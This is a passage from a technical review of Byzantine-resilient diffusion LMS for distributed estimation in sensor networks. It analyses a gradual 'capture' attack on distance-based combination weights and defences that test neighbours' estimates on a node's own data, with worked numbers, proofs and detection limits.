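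Such methods also require a choice of $F$. In the algorithm Li and colleagues propose for diffusion LMS, each node discards $F$ messages per round. If $F$ is too small, an attacker's messages may get through, but if it is at least as large as the neighbourhood, the node runs plain LMS alone. $F$ is also meaningless if one attacker can join under several names. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) suggests registering all participants in advance to prevent this.

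### The argument for error-driven weights

Error-driven weights assume no bound on numbers. The hope that they nevertheless resist deception rests on four premises:

1. A harmful message has a large measured error.
2. The yardstick for that error is outside the deceiver's reach.
3. Past error predicts future error.
4. The errors of different neighbours are independent.

If harm always appears as error against a reference that nobody can tamper with, a node will give a harmful neighbour less weight. The third premise is needed because a node that uses a moving average judges a neighbour's current message partly by its earlier ones. The fourth lets the node weigh each neighbour separately and add up the results, as in the inverse-variance formula.

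A stuck sensor usually satisfies all four premises. The neighbour that always sends 11 is far from a settled node's estimate, cannot influence the comparison, will be just as wrong later and acts alone. But even this simple fault may not satisfy the first premise when the target moves. Suppose a neighbour is stuck at 1.01 and the true value jumps from 1 to 2. A reading of 2 lifts the node's own estimate from 1.00 to 1.10, and its three honest neighbours also send 1.10. Their squared distance from the node's last estimate is 0.01 each, against 0.0001 for the stuck neighbour, so the most harmful message has the smallest measured error. With weights based on this round alone, the stuck neighbour gets 96% of the weight and the combined estimate is 1.013.

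A mimic does this on purpose by sending a value very close to the node's last estimate, shifted slightly towards a false target. Under distance-based weights, it also weakens the second premise, because messages are compared with the node's last estimate, which already contains the mimic's earlier messages. A node's own readings are a safer reference, since no message can change them. Self-reported noise levels are the worst choice, because a mimic can misreport them. Karimireddy and colleagues similarly object that schemes that weight participants by reputation have to trust everyone to report correct statistics. A mimic also doesn't need to look unusual. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) describes an attack on distributed training that is statistically indistinguishable from honest behaviour in any single round.

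The third premise can fail when a node turns bad after behaving well. Under distance-based weights, a node that suddenly jumped to 11 would lose nearly all its weight, so it does better to deviate subtly. Faults can also break this premise. Farhid and colleagues used a signal-to-noise ratio calculated beforehand to decide whether each node would learn from its data or only pass estimates on. In their simulations of ten nodes passing an estimate around a ring, this beat the ordinary algorithm when the sensor failed at a node that only passed estimates on, but not when it failed at a node the method had classed as good. Discarding past information wouldn't solve the problem, though, because methods without memory cannot fully recover from errors that an attacker coordinates across rounds, as Karimireddy and colleagues prove.

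The fourth premise is harder to defend when attackers collude. Suppose a node has four honest estimates, including its own, and three colluders send it identical values with the same measured error as the honest ones. Inverse-error weights give the colluders three sevenths of the total, or 43%. Treating the three messages as one source would reduce their combined weight to 20%. Collusion matters most against methods that rely on a majority. It may be unnecessary against distance-based weights, because Li and colleagues show that several attackers sending a node the same well-chosen message achieve no more than one attacker would.

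### Three standards of success

Whether a defence works also depends on what one asks of it. Li and colleagues call diffusion resilient if every honest node converges to its true value:

$$\lim_{i\to\infty} w_{k,i} = w .$$

With a constant step size, this can hold only approximately. As they point out, a node can meet this standard by ignoring all other nodes, because plain LMS also reaches the true value, though with a larger MSD.

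A more practical demand is that cooperation never leaves a node worse off than working alone. The multi-task paper turns this into a condition on each combination step. In the notation of diffusion LMS, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}\,J_k(w_{k,i}) \le \mathbb{E}\,J_k(\psi_{k,i}),$$

where $J_k$ is the expected squared prediction error on the node's own data. The average of the neighbourhood must predict at least as well as the node's own estimate did just before averaging. In the running example, with the fourth neighbour sending 11, uniform weights fail this test and distance-based weights pass it. A single round proves little, though, because the condition has to hold in every round and against every possible message.

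The weakest standard asks only that the error stay below some fixed bound $B$ whatever the Byzantine nodes send:

$$\limsup_{i\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert w - w_{k,i}\rVert^2 \le B .$$

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove a guarantee of this type, but they bound the excess loss instead of the distance. *A Dynamically Weighted ADMM Framework for Byzantine Resilience* (2025) also aims for a bounded result, using link weights that change over time. LeBlanc and colleagues require that honest nodes' values stay within the range of their starting values. This requirement is sensible if the starting values are good measurements, but means little in a diffusion network whose nodes start from random guesses between −10 and 10.

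How useful the error bound is depends on the size of $B$. A node that never does worse than it would alone has a bounded error, because plain LMS with a small step size has one, but a bounded error can still be far worse than the error of working alone. The lone node in the first numerical example had a typical error of about 0.07, so a defence that guarantees an error of at most 0.5 could leave it with an error about seven times as large.

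## How a deceiver captures weights based on closeness

Distance-based weights cut off a neighbour that always sends 11, because 11 is far from the node's last estimate of 1.00, but they give nearly all the weight to a neighbour that sends 1.002, because it is very close. Li and colleagues built an attack that exploits this. A Byzantine node (the deceiver) stays closer to its target's last estimate than any honest neighbour does and leads the target step by step to a false value. Li and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Resilient Distributed Diffusion for Multi-task Estimation*, describe an earlier version of the attack, which they had presented at a conference in 2018.

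### The message and its step

The deceiver needs the target's last estimate, $w_{k,i-1}$, but receives only the corrected value $\psi_{k,i}$. If the deceiver knows the target's reading and step size, it can undo the correction. In the running example, the step size is 0.1, the reading was 1.20 and the target sent 1.02. Since $1.02 = 0.9\,w + 0.1 \times 1.20$, the last estimate must have been 1.00.

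These are strong assumptions. The deceiver has to know its target's private readings, and if it works out the estimate this way, it must also wait for the target's message before sending its own in the same round. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get the readings by secretly compromising the target's sensors, and learn the algorithm's settings by reverse engineering.

The deceiver then sends

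$$\psi_{a,i} = w_{k,i-1} + r\,\big(z - w_{k,i-1}\big),$$

where $z$ is the false value it wants the target to reach and $r$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the remaining gap it tries to close in one round. The attack works if this step is much shorter than the distance from the target's last estimate to every other message in the neighbourhood, including the target's own:

$$r\,\lVert z - w_{k,i-1}\rVert \;\ll\; \lVert \psi_{\ell,i} - w_{k,i-1}\rVert \qquad \text{for every } \ell \neq a .$$

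If the condition holds round after round, the deceiver's average squared distance becomes far smaller than anyone else's, and its weight approaches one. The target's new estimate is then practically the deceiver's message. Subtracting $z$ from both sides of the message formula gives

$$w_{k,i} - z = (1-r)\,(w_{k,i-1} - z),$$

so the gap shrinks by the factor $1-r$ in each round. The number of rounds until only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the gap is left is

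$$n = \frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log(1-r)} .$$

With $r = 0.002$, the gap halves in about 350 rounds and falls to 0.25% of its original size in about 3,000.

A smaller $r$ makes the condition easier to meet but slows the attack. At $r = 0$ the deceiver would repeat the target's last estimate, capturing the weight without moving the estimate toward the false value. The threshold for $r$ depends on how far away the false value is and how widely the honest messages scatter. Li and colleagues note that an attacker can find a suitable value by trial, starting with a small one and reducing it if the attack fails. In some rounds an honest message will land very close to the target's last estimate by chance. The deceiver could set $r$ to zero in those rounds, but a small fixed $r$ works in practice because the moving average smooths out their effect.

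The false value can also move. If it shifts by $\Delta$ from one round to the next, the deceiver adds $\Delta$ to its message, and the gap still shrinks by a factor of $1-r$ per round. An attacker who only wants to prevent the target from settling can keep changing the false value.

The formula contains the target's own last estimate, so a deceiver with several neighbours sends each one a different message. A radio that broadcasts the same message to everyone would make this harder.

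### The running example with a false target of 2

Suppose the deceiver wants to move the node's estimate of the unknown to 2, and uses $r = 0.002$. The node's last estimate is 1.00, so the deceiver sends $1 + 0.002 \times (2 - 1) = 1.002$. The other four values are the same as before.

| Source of the estimate | Value | Squared distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The node itself, after adapting | 1.02 | 0.0004 | 0.010 |
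| First honest neighbour | 0.97 | 0.0009 | 0.004 |
| Second honest neighbour | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.010 |
| Third honest neighbour | 1.05 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |
| Deceiver | 1.002 | 0.000004 | 0.975 |

The combined estimate is about 1.0019. This round looks normal because the deceiver's message lies in the middle of the honest ones and the result is closer to the truth than any honest value. But in its next message, the deceiver will start from 1.0019 and add about another 0.002.

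Under this rule, the honest neighbours have less influence as the node drifts away from them. Suppose the node has reached 1.50 while its honest neighbours are still near 1, at a squared distance of 0.25. A reading of 1 moves the node's own estimate to 1.45, at a squared distance of 0.0025. The deceiver sends 1.501, at a squared distance of 0.000001, and gets 99.96% of the weight. The node's own data get 0.04% and the three honest neighbours together get about 0.001%, so the node moves to about 1.501.

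The table assumes that all the moving averages start at zero. A deceiver that has behaved well until now takes a little longer to capture the weights. If all five sources have an average squared distance of 0.001 and the forgetting factor is 0.1, the deceiver starts with a fifth of the weight and has two thirds after 20 rounds and 96% after 50. From then on it also needs less information, because the node's last estimate is almost the same as the deceiver's previous message.

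### Why a gradual lie succeeds where a constant one fails

A constant lie is the special case $r = 1$, in which the deceiver sends the false value itself. The running example shows one round for other choices of $r$. Without the deceiver, the combined estimate would be 0.998.

| Step $r$ | Message | Deceiver's weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.00015 | 0.9981 |
| 0.1 | 1.100 | 0.015 | 0.9995 |
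| 0.02 | 1.020 | 0.277 | 1.0041 |
| 0.01 | 1.010 | 0.606 | 1.0052 |
| 0.002 | 1.002 | 0.975 | 1.0019 |

If $\delta$ is the distance of the deceiver's message from the node's last estimate and $S$ is the sum of the inverse squared distances of the other four values (about 6,511), the deceiver's pull is its weight times $\delta$:

$$\text{pull} = \frac{\delta}{1 + S\,\delta^2} .$$

The pull is roughly $1/(S\delta)$ for a distant message and roughly $\delta$ for a very close one, because the node then follows the deceiver almost exactly. In this round, the pull is largest at $\delta = 1/\sqrt{S}$, about 0.012, where it reaches 0.006.

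Distance-based weights limit the damage a deceiver can do in each round, but not the total over thousands of rounds. In each new round, nodes measure distances from the estimate the deceiver has already shifted, so the earlier damage no longer counts as an error.

The first premise behind error-driven weights fails completely, because the most harmful message has the smallest measured error. From the second round on, the deceiver can also influence the reference against which error is measured, since that reference consists almost entirely of the deceiver's previous message. The premise that past error predicts future error does hold, but this helps the deceiver, because a deceiver that was close in the last round will be close in the next.

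Every honest message contains fresh noise from a new reading, which keeps it some distance from the target's last estimate and so reduces the sender's weight. A deceiver does not need to take readings, so it can send a value as close to that estimate as it likes, and the rule treats it as a neighbour with an almost perfect sensor.

Detecting attackers by distance has the same weakness. Li and Koutsoukos mention a scheme in which a node raises an alarm when a neighbour's estimate differs from its own by more than a threshold, and they compare it to adaptive weights. *An Adversary-Resilient Doubly-Compressed Diffusion LMS Algorithm for Distributed Estimation* derives a detector from a Bayesian hypothesis test, and it also compares a distance with a threshold. The derivation gives thresholds a better theoretical basis, but if the distance is measured from the node's own last estimate, no threshold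 can catch this deceiver without also rejecting the honest neighbours, which are further away.

### The attack in simulation

In Li and colleagues' simulation, each of the 100 nodes had to locate one of two targets in a plane, at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9). The step size and the forgetting factor were both 0.01, and the noise variance was between 0.15 and 0.2. Without an attack, the nodes formed two groups and every node found its target.

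The four Byzantine nodes steered their neighbours towards (0.5, 0.5), with $r = 0.002$. All their immediate neighbours ended up there and gave practically no weight to any node but the deceiver. All the other honest nodes found their true targets. The captured nodes' average estimate was almost exactly at the false location after about 3,000 rounds, as the formula predicts.

At the start of the attack on a settled node, the deceiver's step was $0.002 \times 0.57$, or about 0.0011, while the node's own correction was typically about 0.006. The "much shorter" in the condition therefore meant that the deceiver's message was closer than the honest ones by a factor of about five in distance, or 27 in squared distance. This advantage grew as the gap closed.

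The attack barely affected nodes working alone, but it raised the network's mean-square deviation (MSD) well above theirs. However, a few captured nodes dominate the network average. A captured node has a squared error of $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$, while a lone node's MSD in this set-up is about 0.00175. One captured node among the 96 honest ones would add 0.0033 to the network average, enough to make cooperation look worse than working alone. Cooperation was about 180 times worse than working alone for the captured nodes, but the others could still benefit from it.

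A different group, Yu, de Lamare and Yu (2022), later repeated the result in *Design and Analysis of Robust Resilient Diffusion over Multi-Task Networks*, for networks whose sensors occasionally produce wild readings. In their version of diffusion, a node shrinks its correction towards zero when the prediction error is very large. They simulated 64 nodes, two of them Byzantine, with $r = 0.01$ and the same kind of distance-based weights. One reading in a hundred contained extra noise with 10,000 times the usual variance. The two Byzantine nodes captured all of their neighbours, and did so again when the nodes were more scattered.

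In a second application, 36 nodes estimated how a transmitter spread its power over 50 frequency bands. A single Byzantine node again captured all of its neighbours. Protection against outliers in the adapt step doesn't help, because the deceiver acts in the combine step and its messages are not outliers.

Both groups used these simulations to motivate defences that rely partly on a node's own data. In *Resilient Distributed Diffusion for Multi-Robot Systems Using Centerpoint* (2020), Li, Abbas and colleagues also cite the attack as a reason not to rely on adaptive weights, and propose a generalised median instead.

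### A deceiver that sees only the messages

Li and colleagues' weaker attacker sees only the messages exchanged in the target's neighbourhood. It can't undo the target's correction, so it has to find the last estimate another way.

That estimate was a weighted average of the messages the target received one round earlier. The deceiver has seen those messages and lacks only the weights. It guesses the weights, uses them to predict the target's next message, and adjusts the guess in small steps to reduce the prediction error. After each step it sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. It then applies the usual message formula to the estimate these weights imply.

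This method treats the target's correction as negligible, which is reasonable for a settled node, whose corrections are small and average to zero. It is less reasonable for a node that the deceiver has already moved. At 1.50 in the running example, the average correction is −0.05, fifty times the size of the deceiver's own step of 0.001. If the inferred estimate were off by that much, the deceiver's message would be no closer to the target's last estimate than the target's own new value is.

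In the simulation, the weaker deceivers captured only a few of their neighbours, and most of the others reached their true targets. The accuracy of the guesses varied from neighbour to neighbour, and the attack was more likely to succeed where the guesses were accurate throughout. The network's MSD was still higher than that of nodes working alone, but three captured nodes out of 96 would have been enough to cause this.

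The two simulations don't isolate the value of knowing the readings, because the noise differed as well. The weaker deceivers faced a noise variance of 0.75 to 0.85, four to five times that in the first simulation. More noise scatters the honest messages more widely, which leaves the deceiver more room for error, but it also makes the target's weights harder to infer. The weaker attack might therefore do better or worse with less noise. Li and colleagues show that an attacker can sometimes succeed without the private readings, but they don't show how often.

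### Does the influence stop at the immediate neighbours?

Four deceivers in a network of 100 misled only their own neighbours. Li and colleagues argue that, in general, a deceiver can't change the final estimate of any node that isn't its neighbour.

They consider an honest node $\ell$ with no link to the deceiver. It is linked to a group of honest nodes, and the deceiver has led all of these to a false value $z$. Suppose $\ell$ has settled at a false value $z'$, and let $A$ be the total weight it gives to the group. Putting these values into the combine step and rearranging gives

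$$A\,(z' - z) = \text{a weighted sum of the nodes' latest corrections} .$$

The weights change slowly, so the left side is nearly constant. The right side is random, because each correction depends on a new noisy reading. Li and colleagues conclude that the two sides can be equal only if both are zero. They rule out $z' = z$, because the corrections would not vanish there. This leaves $A = 0$, with $\ell$ at its true value.

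The argument is heuristic, although the paper presents its conclusion as a lemma. It assumes that estimates settle at exact values, but with a constant step size they never stop fluctuating. Even an honest node at the true value makes a random correction in every round, so the argument, taken literally, would also rule out settling at the true value. Li and colleagues avoid this only by treating the correction at that value as zero. The 2018 version, with a single node between the deceiver and $\ell$, also equates a constant with a random quantity.

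A calculation with averages suggests that the claim can fail. Suppose the true value is 1, $u = 1$, the step size is 0.1 and the noise variance is 0.04. A deceiver holds five nodes at 2, and $\ell$ is linked only to these five. Each of the five still corrects its estimate with its own readings before sending it, so their messages average 1.90. If the last estimate of $\ell$ was also 1.90, the messages have an average squared distance from it of 0.0004, from noise alone. Its own reading moves $\ell$ to 1.81 on average, at a squared distance of about 0.0085. Node $\ell$ therefore gives its own data less than 1% of the weight and stays at about 1.90.

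If the five nodes had jumped from 1 to 2 in a single round, $\ell$ would have cut them off. But with $r = 0.002$ they move by at most 0.002 per round, and the same arithmetic at values in between indicates that $\ell$ would follow them to 2. The calculation ignores fluctuations in $\ell$'s estimate, so it isn't a proof either. Honest neighbours beyond the deceiver's reach would also hold $\ell$ back, which may be why the deceiver's influence went no further in the simulations.

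This affects how many nodes an attacker must compromise to mislead a whole network. One deceiver is enough to mislead a target, so if influence stops at immediate neighbours, every honest node must have at least one compromised neighbour. The compromised nodes then form what graph theorists call a dominating set, meaning that every node outside the set is linked to at least one member. In a star-shaped network, the central node alone is a dominating set. In a ring of 12 nodes, the smallest dominating set has four nodes, one at every third position. Finding the smallest dominating set is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly for every large network, but Li and colleagues note that simple greedy methods work well in practice.

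They describe compromising a dominating set as both necessary and sufficient for misleading every node. Sufficiency follows from the attack, provided that the deceivers can meet its condition at every neighbour, but necessity depends on the heuristic argument. Yu and colleagues repeat the claim that influence stops at direct neighbours, citing Li and colleagues and giving no new proof.

If influence can travel further, an attacker may need fewer nodes than the smallest dominating set contains, so the size of that set is not a reliable safety margin. In the calculation above, the deceiver has no link to $\ell$ and so is not a dominating set on its own, yet it would pull all six honest nodes far from the truth.

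## Testing a neighbour's estimate on one's own data

A deceiver can move a node's last estimate, but not the node's own sensor readings. In 2020, the group behind the capture attack proposed two defences that test a neighbour's estimate by how well it predicts those readings. One discards a fixed number of messages each round, and the other discards any message whose estimate predicts the readings worse than the node's own estimate does.

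### Discarding F messages per round

The first defence is R-DLMSAW, a resilient version of diffusion LMS with distance-based weights. Each node stores its latest readings (100 of them in the simulations of Li and colleagues) and computes the average squared error with which each message predicts them. This estimates $J_k(\psi_\ell)$, the neighbour's loss on the node's own data. The node then goes through every way of leaving out $F$ members of its neighbourhood, and computes a cost for the weighted average of the rest:

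$$\text{cost} = \frac{\sum_{\ell}\gamma_{\ell k}^{-4}\,J_k(\psi_\ell)}{\big(\sum_{\ell}\gamma_{\ell k}^{-2}\big)^2} = \sum_{\ell} a_{\ell k}^2\,J_k(\psi_\ell) .$$

The sums run over the members that remain, and $\gamma_{\ell k}^2$ is the usual moving average of squared distance. The node leaves out the set whose removal gives the lowest cost, so the loss helps determine which members are excluded. The node then combines the rest using ordinary distance-based weights.

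A neighbourhood of $n$ members has $\binom{n}{F}$ sets to try, and the node has to repeat the search in every round. With 10 members, there are 10 sets for $F=1$ and 252 for $F=5$. With 20 members, there are 15,504 sets for $F=5$ and 184,756 for $F=10$.

In the simulation with 100 nodes, four of them Byzantine, $F=1$ was enough for every honest node to reach its true target, and the captured links disappeared. $F=5$ also stopped the attack, but it left the network's mean-square deviation (MSD) almost the same as that of nodes working alone. Against the weaker attacker, which sees only messages, $F=1$ again brought every honest node to its target. Some nodes kept their links to Byzantine neighbours because those neighbours' messages had a lower loss than an honest neighbour's.

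A large $F$ is expensive because a node discards $F$ messages whether or not anyone is attacking. If the discards split the network into separate pieces $S_1, S_2, \dots$, each piece can average out only its own noise, and Li and colleagues get

$$\mathrm{MSD} \approx \frac{\mu M}{2N}\sum_j \frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{k\in S_j}\sigma_k^2 .$$

If the noise is equal at every node, this is a lone node's MSD times the number of pieces divided by $N$. For 100 nodes, that is 1% of a lone node's MSD when the network is connected and 10% when it is split into ten pieces. To choose $F$, Li and colleagues suggest that a node also run plain LMS for comparison, start with $F=0$, and keep raising $F$ by one as long as the cost function is higher with cooperation than without it.

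The argument for the algorithm's resilience is that a node keeps a Byzantine message only if doing so gives a lower cost than keeping some honest message. A message that lowers the cost, the argument goes, does no harm. This reasoning depends on the accuracy of the cost formula.

### The noise that all the errors share

The formula comes from squaring the prediction error of the weighted average, $\sum_\ell a_{\ell k}(d-u\psi_\ell)$. The square contains one term for each member and a cross term for each pair. Li and colleagues keep the first kind and drop the cross terms, which would be right if the errors averaged to zero and were independent. But the node tests every message on the same reading, so every error contains the same measurement noise:

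$$d-u\,\psi_\ell = u\,(w-\psi_\ell) + v .$$

With the cross terms back in, the cost is

$$J_k\Big(\sum_\ell a_{\ell k}\psi_\ell\Big) = \sigma_k^2 + \mathbb{E}\Big(u\,\big(w-\sum_\ell a_{\ell k}\psi_\ell\big)\Big)^2 .$$

The noise part is $\sigma_k^2$ whichever messages the node keeps, but the published formula gives it as $\sigma_k^2\sum_\ell a_{\ell k}^2$, which is smaller when the weights are more even. The algorithm therefore favours even weights for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

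In the running example, the node catches the deceiver because of this mistake. In the first round of the attack, the deceiver sends 1.002 and gets 97.5% of the weight. The sum of squared weights is 0.33 if the node leaves out the deceiver and at least 0.95 if it leaves out anyone else. All five losses are close to the noise variance, so this difference leads the node to drop the deceiver. Under the exact cost, the node would have kept it. The lowest value of that cost exceeds the noise variance by 0.000003 with the deceiver included and by 0.000004 without it, because at this point the deceiver's message is closer to the truth than any honest one.

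R-DLMSAW removes the deceiver because its weight is too large, and the capture attack needs nearly all the weight. A deceiver that knows the rule could aim for a smaller share. If it sends 1.02 instead of 1.002, it gets 28% of the weight before any removal, the same as each of two honest values. R-DLMSAW then minimises the cost by removing the third honest neighbour, whose value is 1.05, and the deceiver's share rises to 29%. The honest values still pull the node back, so a single round doesn't show how far such a deceiver could lead it. Li and colleagues did not test this variant.

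Yu and colleagues use the same approximation in their 2022 algorithm for networks with impulsive noise, meaning occasional wild readings. In the adapt step, they replace the squared prediction error $e^2$ with the Geman–McClure cost,

$$\frac{e^2}{2\,(1+\lambda e^2)} ,$$

which levels off for large errors. The node's correction is then the LMS correction multiplied by $1/(1+\lambda e^2)^2$. With $\lambda=1$, an error of 0.1 keeps 98% of its correction and an error of 10 keeps 0.01%. A larger $\lambda$ gives more protection but slows learning.

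In the combine step, the node drops the one member with the largest value of $\gamma_{\ell k}^{-4}J_k(\psi_\ell)$. This takes one comparison per neighbour instead of a search through sets. In the running example, the deceiver's value is about 10,000 times the next largest, almost entirely because its distance is small. The node would keep a neighbour stuck at 11, which would have the smallest value, but would give it negligible weight.

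The algorithm worked in both applications. In the network of 64 nodes with two Byzantine nodes, every honest node cut its links to them, reached its true target and had a lower error than it would have had alone. R-DLMSAW diverged there because its adapt step has no protection against extreme readings. The results in the 36-node spectrum network were similar. Both simulations had at most one Byzantine node in any neighbourhood, as the basic form of the algorithm assumes. Yu and colleagues also prove convergence, but their proof covers only the honest nodes and lets their weights for one another sum to one, which assumes that the Byzantine messages have already been excluded.

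### Loss-based weights with a filter

In their multi-task paper, Li and colleagues drop distance altogether. They assume that the loss is strongly convex, which means that it rises at least as fast as a parabola of some curvature $m$ as a candidate value moves away from the best one. It follows that

$$\lVert \psi_\ell - w\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{m}\,\big(J_k(\psi_\ell)-J_k(w)\big) .$$

An estimate with a loss near the minimum must therefore be near the truth, and staying close to the node's last estimate doesn't lower a deceiver's loss. The weights are

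$$a_{\ell k} = \frac{1/J_k(\psi_\ell)}{\sum_m 1/J_k(\psi_m)} \quad\text{if } J_k(\psi_\ell)\le J_k(\psi_k), \qquad a_{\ell k}=0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where the sum runs over the members that pass the test. The node always passes its own test. It needs no $F$, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours.

The filter matters more than the weights because every loss includes the noise variance, which hides small differences between estimates. If the noise variance is 0.04, an estimate of 1.00 has a loss of 0.04 and an estimate of 1.05 has a loss of 0.0425, so their weights differ by only 6%.

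The filter is also what gives the guarantee. For any convex loss,

$$\begin{aligned}
J_k(w_{k,i}) = J_k\Big(\sum_\ell a_{\ell k}\psi_{\ell,i}\Big) &\le \sum_\ell a_{\ell k}\,J_k(\psi_{\ell,i}) \\
&\le \sum_\ell a_{\ell k}\,J_k(\psi_{k,i}) \\
&= J_k(\psi_{k,i}) .
\end{aligned}$$

The first line follows from convexity, since the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. The second holds because every member that passed has a loss no higher than the node's own. The third holds because the weights sum to one. Combining therefore never raises the node's loss, which is the condition that cooperation should never be worse than working alone.

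The proof doesn't depend on how many neighbours are honest. If all of them are Byzantine and predict worse than the node, the node keeps only its own estimate and runs plain LMS. A Byzantine estimate passes the test only if it predicts at least as well as the node's own, so it can't raise the loss in that round. The proof also doesn't use the inverse-loss formula, so giving equal weight to every estimate that passes would provide the same guarantee.

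Li and colleagues then add a standard result on learning with a fixed step size. Each adapt step shrinks the expected excess loss, $J_k(w_{k,i})-J_k(w)$, towards a floor, and the combine step can't raise it. In the long run the excess is at most $\mu L s^2/(2m)$, where $L$ is the largest curvature of the loss and $s^2$ measures the noise in the corrections. A node working alone has the same bound.

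Consider the node that a deceiver has already led to 1.50. With a noise variance of 0.04 and losses that the node knows exactly, the rule gives:

| Source of the estimate | Value | Loss on the node's data | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The node itself, after adapting | 1.45 | 0.2425 | 0.05 |
| First honest neighbour | 0.97 | 0.0409 | 0.32 |
| Second honest neighbour | 0.98 | 0.0404 | 0.32 |
| Third honest neighbour | 1.05 | 0.0425 | 0.31 |
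| Deceiver | 1.501 | 0.2910 | 0 |

The combined estimate is 1.02. Distance-based weights took the same node to 1.501.

*Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) proposes a related rule, *UBAR*, which applies a distance test before the loss test. Each node shortlists the neighbours whose models are closest to its own, then chooses among them by loss on its current training sample. *Basil* (2021) describes the two stages the same way. The order could matter for a node that has already drifted. At 1.50, the deceiver is the nearest neighbour and the honest ones are the furthest, so a short enough list would leave out the neighbours that could bring the node back.

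### Three experiments with random liars

Li and colleagues compared their rule with uniform weights, distance-based weights and no cooperation. In the first experiment, each of 100 nodes located one of four targets, with no information about which neighbours shared its target. In the second, 30 people's phones learned to recognise six activities, such as walking upstairs or lying down, from 561 features of the motion data. Ten of the phones had about a tenth as much data as the others. In the third, ten nodes learned to recognise digits with small neural networks, five from handwritten digits and five from synthetic images of digits on random backgrounds.

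The loss-based rule had the best average loss or accuracy in all three, with and without Byzantine nodes, and the honest nodes' results varied least. Nodes with little data gained the most from the rule. Li and colleagues also tested extreme cases, such as 29 Byzantine phones out of 30, where the one honest phone did as well as it would have alone.

The attacks, however, were weak. In the localisation experiment, Byzantine nodes sent random coordinates between 15 and 16, at least 5.9 units from every target. In the other two experiments, they sent models whose entries were random numbers between 0 and 0.1. None of these messages tracked a node's estimate. Li and colleagues cite the capture attack as the reason for their new rule, but they didn't test the rule against it. The experiments show that the loss test rejects random messages and sorts honest neighbours by task, but only the theorem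 addresses attackers whose messages stay close to the truth.

### The smallest displacement a node can detect

The theorem is about the true loss, an average over all the readings a node could take. The node can only estimate this loss from its own data, so how large must a displacement be before the node can detect it?

Take a single unknown, and let $\sigma_u^2$ be the average of $u^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ the noise variance. A neighbour sends $w+\delta$. On $n$ stored readings, its average squared error exceeds that of the true value by

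$$D = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[(v_i-u_i\delta)^2-v_i^2\big] = \delta^2\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i^2 \;-\; 2\delta\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_iv_i .$$

The first term is about $\sigma_u^2\delta^2$ and is the sign of the displacement. The second is chance. It averages to zero and has a standard deviation of $2|\delta|\,\sigma_u\sigma_v/\sqrt n$. The first term is larger than this only if

$$|\delta| > \frac{2\,\sigma_v}{\sigma_u\sqrt n} .$$

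The R-DLMSAW simulation used 100 stored readings, a noise variance of about 0.17 and a $\sigma_u$ of about 1, so the limit is $2\times0.412/10$, or about 0.082. At this displacement, the false value predicts the stored readings better than the true value about 16% of the time. At a displacement of 0.01, it does so 45% of the time, which is close to chance. The capture attack's first step in that simulation was about 0.0011.

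A better way of comparing losses wouldn't help much. For a given set of readings, the average squared error is a parabola in the candidate value, with its minimum at the least-squares estimate, so whichever of two values is nearer to that estimate has the lower loss. The estimate has a standard error of $\sigma_v/(\sigma_u\sqrt n)$, here 0.041, and the detection limit is twice that. A node can therefore judge its neighbours' estimates on its own data only about as precisely as it could estimate the unknown from that data alone.

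Nodes cooperate to get more accurate estimates than they could alone. In the simulation, a lone node had a typical error of about 0.04, and fifty honest nodes with the same target would reduce it to about 0.006. A deceiver could cancel that gain by shifting a node's estimate by 0.04, and the node usually couldn't detect the shift from its stored readings.

The deceiver can't repeat this without limit. Suppose it has already moved the node by $\delta$ and proposes a tiny further step in the same direction. However small the step, the new value has the lower loss only if the least-squares estimate is off by more than $\delta$ in that direction. When $\delta$ is 0.082, this happens about 2% of the time. A shorter step made the deceiver harder to resist under distance-based weights, but it makes almost no difference when the node tests the estimate on its own data. The false location in the simulation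 was 0.57 from each true target, so a node with 100 readings would easily detect the displacement.

Quadrupling the number of readings halves the limit, provided that the target doesn't move in the meantime. The loss-based rule uses a moving average instead of a window. With the forgetting factor of 0.1 from its localisation experiment, this average is equivalent to about 19 independent readings, which would make the limit 2.3 times as high as with 100. The average also mixes the loss of a neighbour's newest message with the losses of older ones, so a neighbour can send good estimates first to help keep its average low when it later sends a bad one.

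Wild readings also raise the limit. Yu and colleagues protect the adapt step against them, but still test neighbours with the plain squared error. In their 64-node simulation, wild readings multiplied the overall noise variance by about 101, which raises the limit about tenfold.

The three-line proof also works for the average loss on a fixed set of stored readings, since that loss is convex too. But there it shows only that the combined estimate fits those readings no worse than the node's own estimate did. Even this guarantee fails in general for neural networks, because their loss isn't convex and the average of two good networks can be a bad one. The good results in the digit experiment are therefore empirical evidence that the theorem doesn't cover.

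### What a node's data cannot determine

The detection limit has $\sigma_u$ in the denominator, so it is infinite for any part of the unknown that a node's readings contain no information about. A sensor that measures only a target's east–west position can't detect a false north–south position from a neighbour. Every north–south value gives the same loss, so the false value ties with the node's own estimate and the filter accepts it. In the theorem, $m$ is then zero and the long-run bound becomes infinite. The node can't learn the missing coordinate alone, so it has to rely on its neighbours for a value it can't check. Whether they can supply it safely depends on how many honest nodes measure that coordinate.

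Weak information causes a milder form of the problem. Suppose the readings have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. An estimate that is off by 0.1 in the first direction has an excess loss of 0.01. One that is off by 0.9 in the second has an excess loss of 0.0081, so it passes the filter, although its squared distance from the truth is 81 times larger. "Never worse" refers to loss, so the MSD can still rise.

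The localisation experiment had some of this weakness. A node's direction readings all pointed along nearly the same line, with a variance between 0.01 and 0.1 around it. If the readings follow the linear model, the detection limit across that line is roughly three to ten times the limit along it. This didn't matter in the experiment because the random coordinates were so far away.

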